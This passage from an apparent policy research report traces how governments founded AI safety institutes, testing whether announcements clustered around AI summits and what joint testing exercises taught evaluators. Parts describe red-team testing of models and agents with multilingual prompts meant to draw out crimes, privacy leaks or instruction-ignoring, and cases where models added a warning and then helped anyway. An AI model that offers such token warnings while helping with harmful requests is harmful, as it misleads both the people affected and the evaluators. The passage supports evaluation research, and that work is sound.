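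The study counts EU rules that apply directly in member states as rules of France, Germany and Italy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which compares how governments define such systems, instead gives the EU its own row and credits France and Germany only with their domestic definitions. Each approach suits its study's purpose, since the first covers the rules a company in France must follow and the second covers what the French government has written. Research on diffusion needs the second approach. Under the first, a single EU decision would create 27 adopters on the same day, which would wrongly appear in the data as a burst of imitation.

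The same rule should apply to any future regional institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes one for the whole continent, building on Kenya's participation in the Network. If African governments create it, it should have its own row, with a note naming the governments that founded it. Adan and colleagues mention regional institutes as a way to avoid duplicating work across countries, so joining one may be a sensible choice, but a national count would record it as a failure to adopt.

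Researchers also need to decide whether city and provincial institutes count. The World Internet Conference study accepts state and provincial rules if the coder notes their scope. Applying the same standard to institutes would make China an adopter in 2024, because Beijing and Shanghai had both opened municipal institutes by then. A study of national governments should leave them out. Zeng Yi co-led the World Internet Conference study and also leads the Beijing institute, which is a reason to have someone else code that case.

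### Renamings, mergers and closures

If coders used only current names, they would exclude Britain, which pioneered the model, or the United States, its closest partner. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, so it qualifies only if coders accept "security" in place of "safety". The American body has changed its name twice, and its current name on NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, contains neither "safety" nor "institute".

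A renamed institute should count as the same adopter if its main task and most of its staff continue. The American institute is still part of NIST and is still responsible for evaluating models for dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. When it was first renamed, in 2025, an advocacy group called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" (quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The institute's list of tasks is better evidence, since its advocates have a reason to claim continuity. That list now also includes protecting American companies from foreign regulation, so a coder should record a change of mandate along with the change of name.

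The second American renaming reveals even less about the institute, which would have changed its name whatever anyone thought of its work. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes an executive order that requires the whole executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but gives the new term the old statutory definition.

When several organisations combine to form an institute, as in France, they count as one adopter. When a government merges an institute into a larger agency, the adoption continues only if an identifiable unit remains responsible for testing models. If the government closes the institute, the coder should record the closing date and keep the adoption in the data, because deleting it would make institutes look more durable than they are.

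Coders need a time limit after which they mark an unfulfilled announcement as lapsed. Two years is generous, since Canada took seven months from announcement to launch, Korea took about six, and Australia's institute was still forming half a year after its announcement.

### When two coders disagree

Two people should code every case separately and write down their evidence before they compare answers. The share of cases on which they agree can overstate how reliable their coding is, because they would often agree by chance when most cases are "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

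Suppose two coders each find ten adopters among thirteen jurisdictions and agree on eleven of the thirteen cases, an observed agreement of 85 per cent. By chance, both would say "yes" with probability (10/13)² and "no" with probability (3/13)², for an expected agreement of 64 per cent. Kappa is (0.846 − 0.645) / (1 − 0.645), or about 0.57, which most researchers would call moderate. With so few cases, a list of the disputed ones is more useful than the statistic, since a reader can look at the evidence for those two and decide.

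Coders should settle a dispute by going back to the founding document, not by splitting the difference or deferring to the senior person. If the document does not answer the question, they should mark the case as unclear and run the analysis both ways.

### How a rule can favour an explanation

Counting adopters by name biases a study towards finding that institutes spread through emulation, because it leaves out every government that did not borrow the label. A government that studied the British institute and copied its testing but not its title would be missing from the list, although it would be one of the best examples of learning.

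Counting by capacity tends to favor learning over emulation as the explanation for the spread. It drops governments with an institute in name only, the cases emulation predicts, and keeps those that built something. It also moves adoption dates later. The US institute published its November 2024 test jointly with the British, so it would count only from the first evaluation it published alone. The British had published their own results by then, so it would look as if the Americans could have learned from them. Dating the US institute from its announcement rules out that possibility.

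Defining adopters by network membership favours summit coordination as an explanation, since all ten members joined at the same time. Defining them by mandate is more neutral between the explanations, but it relies on what governments say. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* warned in 2024 that some institutes' stated goals might differ from their visible actions. Coders should therefore record what an institute does as well as what its founders promised, without requiring good performance for inclusion.

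### A short codebook

1. Count a body if a national government has given it, by a public act, the main task of testing advanced AI models or developing ways to test them.
2. Record its name, its membership of the Network and its working capacity as separate facts about it. None of them decides whether it counts.
3. Give the EU and any regional institute their own rows, and leave out cities and provinces.
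4. Date adoption from the government's first announcement of a particular body. Record the other four dates as well, and repeat the analysis with the opening date.
5. Keep a renamed institute as the same adopter, and note any change in its tasks. Mark it as closed when no unit performs the main task any longer.
6. Mark an announcement as lapsed if no institute has opened after two years.
7. Require a government document, or two reports that do not depend on each other. Otherwise mark the case as unclear.
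8. Have two people code each case, publish their disagreements, and test whether the conclusions change when the unclear cases switch sides.

Under these rules, nine countries count as adopters: the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Korea, Canada, France, Australia and Germany. India's status is unclear until its institute's main task is better documented, and the EU has its own row. Kenya and China are not adopters.

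## Did announcements cluster around the summits?

If governments founded AI safety institutes because of the summits, their announcements should cluster just before or during the meetings. The five relevant meetings were Bletchley Park (1–2 November 2023), Seoul (21–22 May 2024), the Network's first meeting in San Francisco (20–21 November 2024), Paris (10–11 February 2025) and New Delhi (18–19 February 2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) dates the New Delhi summit to 16–21 February, and CSIS puts the San Francisco meeting a day later than the American hosts do. Neither difference changes which announcements fall close to a meeting.

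### What governments agreed at each meeting

In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU resolved to develop "relevant public sector capability" and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but the declaration does not mention institutes. The ten countries and the EU that also joined the session on safety testing went further and planned to invest in public testing "depending on their circumstances", according to the chair's statement from the UK government. Britain offered to help others build their own capability. But the participants accepted a growing role in external testing mainly for models developed within their own countries, and most of them had few or none. The UK government's summary of the summit named South Korea and France as the next hosts, so both had months to prepare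 something to announce.

Governments issued three texts in Seoul. In the Seoul Declaration, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies", which left room for a regulator such as the EU AI Office. They annexed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes and planned to use them, "or other relevant institutions", to share good practice and test data. None of the three texts obliged a government to found an institute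 or set a date for doing so.

In San Francisco, the Network's members agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and including countries at all levels of development. Their work was partly preparation for the Paris summit, where ministers also hoped to have proposals on the level at which an AI system's risks become severe. The existing institutes therefore had a deadline, but Britain and the United States did not sign the summit's closing statement.

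The New Delhi declaration has the broadest support of the summit texts, but it does not mention AI safety institutes. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. They recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of testing tools and good practice, and took note of a network of institutions that use AI in science. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that the United States and China both endorsed the declaration and that it is not binding.

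### The Seoul statement and the founding of the Network

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) matters most for the Network. Its signatories were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, the same governments that had joined the Bletchley session on testing. They commended the work of creating public institutions for AI safety, "including AI Safety Institutes", and listed things they might do together, such as exchanging tests and information about models. On the Network itself, the statement records only a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and sets no conditions for membership.

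Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the Network's ten initial members. CSIS describes both as potential members after Seoul, until an American announcement in September 2024 confirmed that Kenya would take the last place. Adan and colleagues note that the two countries took part through the EU. That doesn't fully explain their absence, because France is also in the EU and had its own seat. France had an evaluation centre and was about to host a summit, while neither Germany nor Italy had announced a body of its own. But the lack of an institute can't have been decisive, since Australia and Kenya were admitted without one. Germany and Italy were most likely content to let the EU represent them, but no government has published its reasons.

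Kenya had not signed the statement of intent, though its minister joined a broader statement the next day. Its admission to the Network fits the Network's stated aim of including all regions and a promise made at Bletchley to support testing in developing countries.

Some sources date the Network's launch to May 2024 and others to November. *Safer together*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, uses May. So does NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), which refers to Raimondo's announcement of the launch in Seoul. Two months later, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024) presented the San Francisco meeting as the launch. The members' mission statement, in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), also says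 they had gathered on 21 November to launch it.

The British announcement, reposted by UKTIN as *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI safety institutes*, explains the confusion over when the network launched. It says the Seoul agreement committed governments to work together to launch a network. They agreed to this in May, and by November the network had members, a chair (the US institute) and a mission statement.

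Whether Canada opened its institute before joining the Network depends on which date is used for the Network's start. The institute opened on 12 November 2024, months after the May date but just over a week before the November one. The May date is better for asking whether the prospect of membership influenced governments, because they could act on it as soon as they knew of it.

### Counting the announcements

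Nine national governments count as adopters. For the first test, an announcement is near a meeting if it came between 14 days before the meeting opened and 14 days after it closed.

| Government | Announced | Position relative to the nearest of the five meetings | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26 October 2023 | 6 days before Bletchley | 2 November 2023 |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | during Bletchley | February 2024 (first director) |
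| Japan | December 2023 | over a month after Bletchley | 14 February 2024 |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | 44 days before Seoul | 12 November 2024 |
| South Korea | May 2024 | during Seoul | 27 November 2024 |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | during Seoul | 22 May 2024 |
| France | 31 January 2025 | 10 days before Paris | 31 January 2025 |
| Australia | 25 November 2025 | 85 days before New Delhi | still being set up in May 2026 |
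| Germany | 8 June 2026 | 109 days after New Delhi | 31 August 2026 |

Five of the nine announcements came near a meeting. If the dates were random, an average of 1.2 would. The period from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2026 covers all the dates in the table and contains 1,096 days. Each meeting lasted two days, so its window is 30 days long, and the five windows together cover 150 days. A date picked at random therefore has a probability *p* of 150/1,096, or about 0.137, of falling in a window.

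The probability of *k* or more among *n* announcements is the binomial tail:

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* announcements out of *n*. With *n* = 9 and *k* = 5, the first term is 126 × 0.137⁵ × 0.863⁴, or about 0.0034. The terms for six to nine announcements add about 0.0004. Random dates would produce a cluster at least this strong about 0.4 per cent of the time, well below the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

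India would be a tenth case if its institute counted. The government announced it in January 2025, which is near the Paris summit only if the announcement came in the last five days of the month. Adding India would make the probability about 0.1 per cent if the announcement came in those five days and 0.7 per cent if it came earlier, so the doubt about India matters little.

### How the result changes with the rules

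| Version of the test | Near a meeting | Share of days covered | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements, 14 days | 5 of 9 | 14% | 0.4% |
| Announcements, 30 days | 5 of 9 | 28% | 7.9% |
| 14 days, without the UK and the US | 3 of 7 | 14% | 5.8% |
| 30 days, without the UK and the US | 3 of 7 | 28% | 31% |
| Opening dates, 14 days | 5 of 9 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 14 days, without the summit hosts (UK, Korea, France) | 2 of 6 | 14% | 19% |
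| 14 days, adding the Network's San Diego meeting | 6 of 9 | 16% | 0.1% |

Widening the window to 30 days doubles the share of days it covers but adds no announcements. Governments that announced near a summit did so within ten days of it, and the others announced at least a month before or after one. This pattern fits ministers saving announcements for the summit audience. A general rise in interest around each summit would probably also have produced some announcements two or three weeks away.

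Leaving out the British and American institutes makes sense. Britain called the Bletchley summit and timed its own announcement for it, so the date of that announcement is not evidence of whether summits spread the model to other governments. Without these two institutes, the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with the narrow window and is unremarkable with the wide one.

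Counting by opening date instead of announcement date gives the same total but a different set of countries. The United States drops out because its institute had no director until February 2024. Canada is added because it opened its institute eight days before the San Francisco meeting, and Korea stays because it opened its own six days after. No government announced an institute around the time of that meeting.

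Dating institutes by the appointment of their leaders removes the cluster. CFG gives such dates for five of the nine adopters (the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and France), and none is within 30 days of a meeting. These dates are poor markers of when the British, Singaporean and French institutes began, since those grew out of older bodies, but they suggest that summits had more effect on when ministers announced institutes than on when governments assembled teams.

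The result also depends on which meetings are counted. San Francisco was a Network meeting, not a summit, so a consistent count would also include the Network's San Diego meeting on 4 and 5 December 2025, which began nine days after Australia announced its institute. If only summits are counted, five of the nine announcements still fall near one, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.1 per cent.

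A further objection is that four of the five meetings took place in the first 17 months, when governments were most interested in AI safety and would have founded more institutes anyway. Ending the test period at the end of February 2025 allows for this. Seven governments had announced institutes by then, five of them near a meeting, and the windows around the meetings covered 23 per cent of the days. The probability of that much clustering by chance is still only about 0.9 per cent, or 8.6 per cent without the two founders.

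### Why the cluster is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest

The binomial formula assumes that each government chose its date independently, but several did not. The British and the Americans were in contact before Bletchley, and Korea and Singapore announced at the same summit. Treating each pair as a single decision leaves seven decisions, three near a meeting, and raises the probability from 0.4 to 5.8 per cent. Nobody knows how closely the governments in each pair coordinated, so the right figure lies somewhere between the two.

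The result is fragile because there are only nine cases. If Korea's statement in Seoul were too vague to count as an announcement, and its institute were dated from its opening instead, the total would still be five because the institute opened close to the date of the San Francisco meeting. If France were dated from 1 July 2024, when its evaluation centre began work, the total would fall to four and the probability would rise to about 2.5 per cent. A researcher who tried enough rules could find one to support either conclusion, so the range of results is more informative than the smallest probability.

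The hosts account for much of the pattern. Britain, Korea and France each announced an institute at, or just before, a summit they hosted. The other six governments' announcements cluster around summits no more than chance could easily produce. Hosts want something to present to their guests. In autumn 2024, CSIS predicted that France might announce its institute at the Paris summit, as Korea had done in Seoul. Observers had come to expect such announcements, and a government could meet that expectation by naming work already under way.

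The largest limitation is that a summit may have affected the timing of a decision but not the decision itself. The test does not distinguish a government that only announced its institute earlier from one that first considered an institute when it was invited.

The test can also miss real influence. A government might sign a summit text, spend two years arguing about money and responsibilities, and then found an institute to keep its commitment. The summit would have led to that institute, but the late founding date would count as evidence against the summits' influence.

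### Japan, Australia and Germany

Japan is the clearest evidence against a simple effect of summits on timing. Kishida announced the Japanese institute more than a month after Bletchley, and it opened in February 2024, although the government could have waited three months for Seoul. This counts against the audience effect, but the timing is consistent with Bletchley having influenced the decision.

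Australia announced its institute 18 months after the Seoul summit and almost three months before the New Delhi summit. After Seoul, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that nations were "responding collectively" to AI and listed the three texts Australia had agreed to, but no institute followed within a year. The announcement came shortly before the Network's San Diego meeting, which officials had mentioned in their briefing to ministers. Australia is therefore a good counterexample to clustering around the summits, but a poor one to clustering around Network meetings. However, a domestic AI event and the government's plans for regulation explain the date at least as well as the San Diego meeting does.

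Germany did not use the New Delhi summit in February 2026 to announce its institute. That month, Antonio Krüger, the head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), called for a national institute and said that other major AI nations were a step ahead, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). But the government did not decide to create one until June, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. The institute opened at the end of August without a photo call, dpa-AFX reported. This suggests that the government was not mainly seeking an international audience.

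The decision still had an international side. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the government also wanted the institute to promote exchange with other countries, and Pralle and colleagues tie the decision to Seoul. Bitkom, an association that wanted a German institute, claims in *Deutsches AI Security Institut auf Weltklasseniveau* (2026) that Germany had expressly committed to supporting the creation or expansion of such institutes and that the government now planned to honour this pledge. But the Seoul declaration supported efforts that were already under way, and Germany had none in May 2024, so it had not promised to found an institute. Bitkom's paper also mentions Mythos before Seoul, and Mythos probably mattered more.

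### What would show that a summit caused an institute

Whether a government funded its institute before or after pledging it at a summit is better evidence of the summit's influence than how close together the summit and the announcement were. Funding that came after the pledge suggests the summit influenced the decision, while funding that came before rules out the summit as the cause. Drafts of the minister's speech would also help, since an institute added in the last week would look like it was included to give the minister something to announce.

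Canada's government promised C$50 million for its institute six weeks before the Seoul summit. Singapore had funded its centre in 2022 and renamed it at that summit. France began its evaluation centre months before the Paris summit. The money or the work came first in all three cases, so the summits can explain at most an institute's name, its launch date or some of its international tasks.

Korea's institute is the one most likely to have resulted from a summit. Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* lists the pledge to form an institute among the summit's results, and the institute opened six months later. According to NIST, the Korean government used the San Francisco meeting, a week before the opening, to commit $1.8 million a year for four years to research on detecting and limiting the risks of AI-generated content, to be spent through the institute's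 programme. At least some of the money was therefore announced after the pledge. But Korea had known since Bletchley that it would host the next summit, and its officials could have planned an institute in the six months between the two. A budget request or ministry plan from before May 2024 would show that the summit was only the occasion for announcing the institute. If the first request dates from after the pledge, the case for summit influence would be much stronger.

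Another approach is to compare governments by how they took part in the summits. Ten countries signed the Seoul statement of intent, and nine of them now have an institute. Six had announced one before the summit ended, which leaves France, Australia, Germany and Italy as the informative cases. Three of these four later founded institutes. None of the 17 other countries that joined only the ministerial statement clearly counts as an adopter, though India might. If three adopters were picked at random from these 21 countries, there would be a 0.3 per cent chance that all three came from the group of four.

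Signing the statement was therefore much more closely associated with founding an institute than the timing of the summits was. But the signatories had already formed a group at Bletchley, and they were mostly large, rich countries with close ties to Britain and the United States, the kind most likely to found an institute anyway. The Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland are also rich and joined only the ministerial statement, and none has become an adopter. Including them makes the comparison somewhat fairer, but the Netherlands and Spain can rely on the EU AI Office, and three countries are too few to separate the effect of signing from the reasons a government was asked to sign.

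## Joint tests and shared tools as evidence of learning

The date a government announced its institute does not show whether it had learned anything from earlier ones. Joint tests are better evidence, because staff from several institutes examined the same models and published their disagreements. But these tests can show only that testers learned how to run a test well. A minister deciding whether to found an institute needs to know whether it makes AI safer or improves policy.

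### What the institutes tested together

The Network has published three joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded what each member did in them and found no later exercises as of October 2026.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented at | San Francisco | Paris | Vancouver |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two as agents for fraud and data leaks, two for cyber-attack, all unnamed |
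| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages, cyber-attack | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, cyber-attack |
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Others that ran models | None documented | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

The joint tests were not all timed to summits. In July 2025, when no summit was near, the results of the third exercise accompanied a Network meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). An outline by Korea AISI gives ICML, a machine-learning conference, as the end point of that exercise, so researchers rather than heads of government had set the deadline.

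### Different scores from the same model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams met weekly and recorded every choice they made. They used two of the benchmarks even though they knew the model had probably almost mastered them, because they wanted to compare procedures.

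On the mathematics problems, Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9 per cent, the British team at 94.8 and the American team at 96.4. All three had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They then exchanged code, read one another's logs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. A model that solves a problem but reaches the length limit before giving the answer gets no credit. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, which narrowed the spread between the institutes from 6.5 points to 1.6.

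Reading comprehension produced a larger gap, and nobody had made a mistake. The score for this test, called F1, combines precision P (the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct words that it found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Charles Darwin" and the model writes "naturalist Charles Darwin", precision is two-thirds, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The British institute's average was 73.3 per cent, Singapore's 77.5 and the American institute's 82.7. The American institute had asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent longer refining detailed instructions, while the other two had given basic instructions.

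The British institute reported a margin of error of 0.4 points, but its score was 9.4 points below the American one. The margin covered only random variation, so a reader who relied on it would have badly underestimated the uncertainty. Differences in setup may also help explain why the two institutes ranked Claude and o1 differently in cyber-attack tests that autumn.

Singapore's correction is a small but clear case of learning. The institute's staff changed a result after seeing evidence from two other institutes. Deference does not explain the change, because the logs showed what had gone wrong.

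### Changes from one exercise to the next

The February 2025 exercise shows that the institutes used what they had learned. For its cyber-attack tests, members agreed on how to instruct the model before running it and used a single testing program. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) contrasts this with the November exercise and credits the change with speeding up the review.

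For the larger language tests, institute staff translated, or checked translations of, more than 6,000 prompts designed to get the models to help with crimes, reveal private information or ignore their instructions. Another model judged the answers, and native speakers checked its judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers disagreed with the judging model on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages.

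The usual cause was an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model listed practical requirements along with some cautions. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the plan.

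The Canadian staff reviewed Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in mind and found that some prompts meant to elicit wrongdoing were harmless in Canada. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016. The staff urged the other institutes to consider local law and culture when choosing prompts. An institute that only translated a British or American test would miss such errors.

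In July 2025 the institutes tested models working as agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes made because of the February exercise. The organisers used two judge models instead of one and asked reviewers to record invented content and faulty reasoning separately. To avoid influencing reviewers, they also kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that reviewers filled in, though reviewers could still consult them. On average, one judge disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other on about 28 per cent. These rates may be higher than February's because agents are harder to judge, but the judge's verdicts may also have influenced reviewers more in February.

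The two agents behaved safely in only about 46 and 23 per cent of tasks on average. With 156 tasks in each language, a difference of two percentage points between languages amounts to about three tasks. The Canadian staff also noticed that some agents began harmful tasks in Farsi but failed to finish them because they could not use the translated tools. A simple pass rate would have hidden this, since an agent that is unable to complete a harmful task can look cautious. The staff expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

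For the cyber-attack tests, British, Australian and EU staff started from the same setup and then varied different settings. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. Doubling an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) produced almost no additional successes. Some failures came from the tests themselves. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

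The institutes also reported one of their findings backwards. In the statistical analysis, a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, hurt model E but left model F largely unaffected. The list of key findings reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's shorter public account, *International joint testing exercise*, so someone who read only a summary could adjust the wrong model.

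After November 2024 the institutes mostly divided the work among themselves. Singapore ran the main language tests in both later exercises, and Japan and Australia each repeated one language in February. The UK ran the February cyber-attack tests alone. This saved effort, but the institutes had found the errors in November by running the same test independently, and fewer teams now did so.

### Who learned to run a test

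Countries could take part in a joint test without running a model. According to Adan and colleagues, Singapore and the UK led and ran tests in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya have no documented runs in any of them. Canadian staff translated prompts, reviewed answers and wrote analyses. Kenyan staff did the same for Kiswahili and, in July 2025, also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform.

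The Kenyan tasks are evidence that the institutes with more resources also learned from Kenya, as they had not written tests for these local risks. But Kenya did not set the scoring rules, and no public document gives it a right to rerun the tests. It therefore learned less about doing the work alone than its authorship of the reports might suggest. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is rich, so lack of money does not explain the whole pattern.

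Adan and colleagues also refer to a Kenyan AI safety institute with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years. This weakens the case that Kenya joined the Network with no institute behind it. Four Kenyans contributed to the later reports, so Kenya had people doing the work. But the reports describe the participants as institutes and "government mandated offices", so it is unclear which Kenya had. A dated founding decision would settle this.

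The best evidence that a joint result led to new work comes from Singapore and Korea. The July 2025 exercise had shown that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore AISI (2026) cites this observation as the reason for a further joint evaluation, which the Singaporean and Korean institutes carried out without the rest of the Network and published in June 2026.

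### Inspect, Moonshot and the Engineering Playbook

Inspect is the British institute's open-source software for running evaluations. It sends tasks to a model, scores the outcome and records each step in a full log that testers elsewhere can read. Singapore has a comparable tool called Moonshot. The November 2024 exercise used both, partly to find out how well they worked together.

The tools then spread depending on which institute was leading. Singapore ran the language tests on Moonshot in both later exercises. The UK ran the February cyber-attack tests in Inspect, and staff from other institutes used it to examine the logs. In July, the British, Australian and EU teams again used Inspect's formats, together with a version of a cyber benchmark that the American institute had built. The Americans did not take part in that exercise. The Shanghai laboratory, which is outside the Network,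 also used Inspect in 2025.

The institutes had a practical reason to share software, because the November exercise had shown how much time they could lose reconciling different setups. Learning therefore explains their use of a common tool better than emulation does, though this does not show that Inspect was better than Moonshot or any other program. Sharing also carries the risk that Thurnherr described, since teams that use the same faulty task, such as the one with the wrong file name, will all get wrong results.

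The British institute showed its newly released Engineering Playbook to other members in July 2026. To establish that another institute learned from it, a researcher would need to find a procedure that changed afterwards and a document that credits the playbook, as the February 2025 report credits the November test.

### What the Network published in 2026

The Network's recent publications are mostly guidance on method. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members published a statement in February 2026, summarised in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed on eight points:

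- evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it;
- they should explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- they should decide whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use;
- they should check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- they should describe each evaluation separately;
- non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings;
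- results should include estimates of uncertainty and reflect realistic conditions;
- evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these recommendations match problems from the joint tests. Reading transcripts had exposed Singapore's scoring error, the reading scores had depended on how hard testers tried to get the best from the model, and human reviewers had caught mistakes in languages other than English. This suggests but does not prove that the joint tests led to the recommendations, because good evaluators might have made the same ones without any joint test.

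NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said that the consensus reflected many of the American institute's existing efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and that the institute would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. NIST had a reason to claim credit, but the Network's next publication supports part of the claim.

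In July 2026, members of the Network met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide for independent evaluators. The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on benchmark evaluations. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities, and keeping logs and fixing faults. The UK was coordinating the Network that year, so the group's use of American guidance shows that technical ideas were not spreading only from the UK.

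The February statement had also left five questions open, and three institutes took one each:

- Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the tools and settings around a model. It recommended realistic test environments and measures of how a system reaches its result as well as of the result itself.
- Canada's institute considered what evaluators should disclose. It argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details that could help someone misuse a model or that would spoil a test, such as datasets on biological or cyber threats.
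- France's INESIA asked what to do first when money, time or expertise is short. It advised evaluators to identify the decision their work will inform, begin with light tests, and go deeper only if these find something.

The other two questions, whether to base tests on a theory of how harm would occur and how flexible report templates should be, were left for later work. The three papers show that institutes with far less experience of unreleased models than the British institute were helping to write the field's advice. The papers are weaker evidence of learning than a change in an institute's own tests would be, since an institute can publish good advice without following it.

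### Offers of help and shared funding

In April 2026, after the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, offered to work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Like Donelan two years earlier, Kendall had an interest in presenting Britain as a country others learn from. France and Canada already had institutes, so anything they wanted to learn could only be about improving them. Germany had none, and its National Security Council decided to create one about six weeks after Kendall's offer.

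The British institute, together with Canadian and Australian bodies, also funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. This partnership shows that the funders agree on which research matters, but it is weak evidence of learning, since governments can pool money without any of them changing its views.

### Learning whether an institute is worth having

A government could not decide whether to found an institute from the results of any of the joint tests. The organisers said the results were not their main interest, and the February 2025 report warned readers not to treat them as a sign that a model was unsafe or ready for release. The organisers anonymised the models' scores, and in July they withheld the models' names as well. These choices suited a study of methods, but they made it impossible to trace whether a developer had fixed a weakness the institutes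 found.

Evaluating an institute's effect would require different evidence. For developers, this would include what the testers told a company before a release, what the company then changed, and whether it would have found the problems without them. For policy, it would include a decision that ministers made differently because of a test. Companies hold much of the evidence about developers and governments much of the evidence about policy, and both may have reasons to keep it confidential.

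The founding texts from Japan, Canada, France and the EU cite no such evaluation. Germany comes closest, because its digital minister named the British institute as an example after that institute had tested Mythos. The test is evidence that an institute can do its work, and a reasonable ground for wanting one, but it does not show that anyone became safer. Wählisch later advised Germany on how to run an institute the government had already created.

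### Why later cooperation cannot explain the founding

Six of the nine adopters had announced their institutes before the Network published its first joint test on 20 November 2024, so those results cannot have influenced their decisions. France announced INESIA two months later, but its evaluation centre had been working since July. Only Australia and Germany decided late enough for joint results to have mattered much.

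Close cooperation among existing institutes does not show that governments founded them in order to cooperate. Governments that care about AI safety are more likely both to found an institute and to join a test, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Some governments may have founded an institute because they expected to join the Network, and China created its association partly for that purpose. Evidence of such a motive has to date from before the decision to found the institute, such as a memo arguing that a country without one would be left out.

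Australia is the only adopter that clearly cooperated with others before creating its institute. Its staff ran models in the February 2025 exercise and again in a later one, four months before ministers announced the institute. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the later exercise. Officials could have learned from this that they needed a permanent team, or equally that they could take part without one. The legible parts of their briefing to ministers cite no test result, so a wish to remain a credible partner seems a likelier motive than anything learned from the tests.

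## Budgets, staff, access and published work

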